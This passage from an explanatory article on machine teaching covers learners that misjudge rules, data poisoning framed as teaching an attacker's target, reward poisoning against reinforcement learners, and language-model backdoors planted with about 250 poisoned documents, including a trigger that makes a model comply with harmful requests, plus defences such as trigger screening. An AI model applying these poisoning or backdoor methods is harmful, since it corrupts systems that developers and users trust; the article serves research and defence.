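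Training on the learner's mistakes is still useful in moderation. The researchers' method doubles the training set each round and takes a fifth of the new examples from the learner's mistakes. It did significantly better than random batches in 33 combinations and significantly worse in 9. When the researchers raised the share of mistakes to 90%, the method did better in 19 and worse in 38.

### Learners that misjudge whether a rule fits

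Most of the guarantees above require a learner that can reliably tell whether a classifier fits an example. People and language models sometimes get this wrong. For example, someone considering the rule "multiples of 7" may decide that 91 doesn't fit it, and reject the rule even though it is correct. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, from May 2026, develops a theory of teaching for learners that make such errors.

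In this theory, each pair of a rule and an item has an error rate, the probability that the learner gets the rule's label for that item wrong. A naive learner discards a rule as soon as it seems to contradict an example. With an error rate of 5%, the correct rule has a 36% chance of remaining after 20 examples. A prudent learner instead counts how many examples each rule seems to fit and chooses the rule with the highest count. The learner can still choose the wrong rule, so the teacher aims for a high probability that the chosen rule agrees with the correct one on most items.

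According to the paper's first theorem, extra examples never reduce a prudent learner's chance of success if the error rates are below one half and are the same for every rule, but this is not true in general. Suppose there are two rules, and the learner sees one item on which they differ, with an error rate of 10%. The learner counts the correct rule as fitting and the other as not fitting with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Adding a second item on which the rules differ, with an error rate of 40%, lowers the chance that the correct rule has the higher count to about 75%. A teacher therefore has to avoid items that the learner finds confusing, even when their labels are informative.

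The researchers tested the idea on GPT-5-nano, a small language model, with its reasoning set to minimal. The rules were "multiples of k" for k = 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and the items were the numbers from 1 to 1,000. To measure the error rates, they asked the model 20 times for each pair of k and number whether k divides the number. They then gave the model a number that only one of the five values of k divides and asked which value that was. Numbers with low error rates led to wrong answers less than 10% of the time, while numbers with high error rates often led to wrong answers more than half the time. A simple selection method based on the error rates picked 10, 14, 11, 13 and 34 as examples for the five rules, and the model was wrong at most 2% of the time on each.

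The selection rule failed when the model had to combine two examples, for instance that the answer divides 35 but does not divide 119. The model was wrong 39% to 100% of the time, depending on the target, while random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time. The success with single examples is also not very surprising, because checking whether 7 divides a number is almost the same task as finding which of five numbers divides it. Stronger models made almost no mistakes when checking divisors, so the researchers could not use them for this test.

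Such errors would also disrupt Dasgupta and colleagues' interactive teacher. If the learner's only remaining mistakes are on examples it has already received, the teacher has nothing new to send. The 2026 theory handles errors by giving the teacher much more information, namely the full list of possible rules and the learner's error rate for each rule and item. Measuring those rates for just five rules and 1,000 numbers took 100,000 questions.

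## What the results imply for attackers who cannot see inside the learner

Dasgupta and colleagues write about a teacher who wants to help the learner, and they do not discuss attacks. But one of the four, Xiaojin Zhu, treats data poisoning as a form of teaching in other work. In data poisoning, an attacker supplies or alters training data so that a learner ends up with a model the attacker wants. The attacker is the teacher, and that model is the target.

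### Poisoning as teaching

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, describe an attacker who changes the original training data D₀ into D. The learner does not notice and trains on D as usual, which produces a model θ. The attacker chooses D to minimise

R(θ) + E(D, D₀),

where R measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants and E measures how much the attacker has changed the data. In their survey, Zhu and colleagues write the same problem as a special case of machine teaching. The attacker chooses a change δ to minimise ‖θ − θ*‖ + η‖δ‖, where θ* is the attacker's target, η is the weight on keeping the change small, and θ = A(D₀ + δ) is the model that the learning algorithm A produces.

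The attacker has to know how the learner turns data into a model, because the learning algorithm A is part of the problem. Security researchers call this a white-box attack, as opposed to a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only what the learner does. Mei and Zhu assume full knowledge of the algorithm, which they call a strong assumption but a starting point. Their method calculates how the trained model would shift if each data point moved slightly, then adjusts the data step by step. In one test on 4,601 emails, the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit". The method achieved this with an effort score of 232, compared with 390 for setting the word's frequency to zero in every email.

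Another of Mei and Zhu's examples shows how much an attack depends on the learner's algorithm. The data are the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A least-squares line through them falls by about 0.1 days per year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend. If E is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole series, changing the values at the two ends by up to about five days. If E is the total number of days changed, the best attack alters only the final year, by about 170 days. This second attack would fail against a learner that minimised absolute errors instead of squared ones, because a single extreme year would hardly affect it. Mei and Zhu add that a human analyst aware of this kind of attack would know to check the extreme values.

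### Teaching the attacker's target

Theorem 3, the guarantee for the interactive teacher, holds even when the teacher cannot see inside the learner. Dasgupta and colleagues do not apply it to attacks, but the proof does not depend on the target h* being correct. An attacker can replace h* with any other classifier g in H, treat every disagreement with g as a mistake, and run the same algorithm. The bound still holds, with t now the size of the smallest teaching set for g.

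In the example with thresholds on the numbers 1 to 1,000, the correct rule gives label 1 from 401 upwards. Suppose an attacker wants the learner to use 601 instead, so that it mislabels the 200 numbers from 401 to 600. The smallest teaching set for this target is 600 with label 0 and 601 with label 1, and only the first label is false. An attacker who doesn't know that the learner uses thresholds, but has a good upper bound on N, needs at most about 211 examples on average, the same bound as for a helpful teacher. So hiding a model's internals does not by itself prevent an attacker from controlling it efficiently, if the attacker can supply the training data, make the learner retrain and query the result.

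The attacker also has to be able to give false labels, because true labels can never rule out the correct classifier if H contains it. But true labels can still mislead a particular learner. A support vector machine that receives only two correctly labeled points, 400 with label 0 and 801 with label 1, puts its boundary halfway between them, at 600.5, and so learns the attacker's target.

### What the attacker must control

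Theorem 3 assumes that the teacher supplies all the training data, but most attackers can only add to data that others have collected. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training dataset for language models.

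One clean example can be enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the learner already has a correct example, 500 with label 1, but the attacker's target classifier labels 500 as 0. A consistent learner can then never return the target, whatever examples the attacker adds. If the attacker sends 600 with label 0, no threshold fits both examples, so the learner has no consistent classifier to return.

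A learner that minimises its mistakes would still return a classifier, and the attacker could try to add enough examples to outweigh the clean data. If the clean data contain each of the 1,000 numbers once, the attacker's target is wrong on 200 of them. The attacker then needs 201 copies of the number 600, labelled 0, to make the target the threshold with the fewest mistakes. If the clean data contain each number 1,000 times, the attacker needs 200,001 copies. When clean data contradict the attack directly, as here, the number of examples the attacker needs grows in proportion to the amount of clean data.

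The attacker's target must also lie in H, the set of classifiers the learner can represent. For example, no training data can make a threshold learner mislabel only the point 500. A large neural network can represent far more targets, but the attacker then has more wrong classifiers to rule out and may need every example in the pool.

The attack also relies on the learner fitting every example. A learner that tolerates a few training errors may ignore the examples the attack depends on, and some systems filter out suspicious data before training.

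Finally, the attacker needs repeated access. For thresholds on a million items, for example, the attacker needs about 42 rounds of retraining to make the 42 million probes. A spam filter that updates itself constantly might allow this many rounds, although its operator could notice the queries. The developer of a large language model is unlikely to repeat the main training run 42 times. Later stages of training may give the attacker more chances, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) lists instruction tuning and learning from human feedback among the points where poisoned data can enter.

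An attacker could practise on a private copy of the learner, but the examples may not work on the original. The teaching algorithm stops as soon as the copy returns the target classifier, even if other classifiers also fit the examples. The copy might return the attacker's target, "1 from 601 upwards", after seeing only that 600 has label 0. The real learner could return "1 from 800 upwards" from the same example.

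### Why the negative results are not a defence

According to Theorems 1 and 2, a teacher who cannot test the learner may have to send the whole pool. The theorems are about controlling every prediction of the least helpful learner possible. Many attackers want much less than that, so the theorems don't show that a model is safe if outsiders can't query it while it is learning.

Zhu and colleagues include attacks that aim only to change the label of one chosen item. Against a consistent learner, the attacker can supply that item with the desired label, as long as some classifier in H fits it together with the rest of the data. In the construction for Theorem 1 with 1,000 possible features, exact teaching takes 2,000 examples, but setting the label of one item takes only one. The attacker doesn't need to query the learner or know which feature it uses.

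The theorems also measure only the number of examples. An attacker who can send the whole pool to a consistent learner that trains on no other data can control it without making any queries.

### Attackers who know only part of the picture

Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, studied which mistakes about the learner matter most when a teacher plans all the examples in advance. They focus mainly on education but name data poisoning as another application of machine teaching. Their learner gives each hypothesis a score. After each example, it takes every hypothesis that got the example wrong and multiplies its score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. It then picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its score.

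Teaching still works if the teacher is somewhat wrong about the initial scores. If each of the teacher's estimates is within 20% of the true score, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times what the teacher was aiming for. A mistake about the learning rate η can be much worse. Suppose there are two hypotheses, one always right and one always wrong, and the wrong one starts with a score 100 times higher. A teacher who thinks η is 0.9 expects five examples to reduce the error to 0.1%. If η is really 0.5, the error after five examples is 76%.

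Devidze and colleagues also simulated teaching a learner to tell moths from butterflies, using 160 images and 67 hypotheses. Overestimating the learning rate could leave the learner with a high error, and underestimating it could make the teaching set very large. The main problem seemed to be that the teacher misjudged when to stop, and they suggest checking the learner's actual progress instead. This suggests that an attacker could make up for some ignorance about the learner with a few queries to see whether the attack has worked. However, Devidze and colleagues doubt that it is practical to work out everything about the learner through interaction, because this requires so much data from it.

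Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied a black-box attack in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*. They call poisoning "mathematically equivalent" to machine teaching with the attacker as the teacher, and they cite Dasgupta and colleagues among earlier work on teachers with limited information. In their study, many reinforcement learning agents take turns learning the same task, each finding out by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. The attacker knows neither the agents' algorithms nor the environment, but can watch what the agents do and change every reward they receive.

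The attack has two phases. In the first, the attacker replaces all rewards with coin flips. An agent that learns reliably must try every action often enough to find out that none is better than the others, so the attacker can learn how the environment works by watching. In the second, the attacker leaves the rewards for the desired actions unchanged and lowers the others just enough to make those actions worse. For example, if the desired action has a reward of 0.5 and another action has a reward of 1, the attacker lowers the other action's reward by slightly more than 0.5. A good learner soon stops choosing that action, so the attacker rarely has to interfere again.

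Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the average cost of this attack can come close to that of the best known white-box attack. The cost of the first phase, averaged over L agents, is of order (log L)/L, so it is negligible with many agents but could make up most of the total with only a few. The proof also requires a finite set of situations and actions, and agents that learn well enough to make few mistakes in the long run. Like consistency in Theorem 3, this last assumption ensures that the learner responds reliably to its data, so the attacker doesn't need to see the learner's internals.

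### Backdoors in language models

Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor attack that needs neither queries nor repeated training. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, and in this case the behaviour was producing gibberish. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

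The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 620 times as many as the attack used.

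The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

This does not contradict Theorems 1 and 2, because the attacker wants one narrow behaviour and doesn't care exactly how the model responds to everything else. The threshold example also suggests why the number of poisoned documents need not grow with the clean data. In that example, the attacker had to outvote clean examples with the opposite label. A rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so clean documents contain almost no direct evidence against the backdoor. Another factor, which Souly and colleagues mention,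 is that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

In a separate experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers do before release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model in their study was much smaller than leading models, and that producing gibberish is far simpler than, for example, secretly sending out private data. The result therefore doesn't establish that 250 documents could plant such a complex behaviour in a leading model.

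There is not yet a complete theory of how the attack scales. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the damage from the best attack grows as a power of the poisoned share of the data. The exponent depends on whether the model becomes very large before or after the poisoned share becomes very small. Applying this result to real language models requires assumptions about their training that researchers have not yet confirmed.

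Defenders can query the model too, but like the interactive teacher facing all-but-one rules, they may have to test every input to be certain. *ToxScreen* (2026) narrows the search to a list of candidate triggers. The planted trigger ranked first by success rate in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. Some ordinary phrases also bypassed the model's safeguards, so a high success rate did not prove there was a backdoor, and *ToxScreen* needed a second measurement to distinguish these phrases from planted triggers.

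The defender may not need to find the exact trigger. In one test, the attacker planted a set of phrases for a single concept instead of one fixed phrase. A model with a "Joe Biden" trigger also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", which were not among the planted phrases, with success rates of up to 97%.
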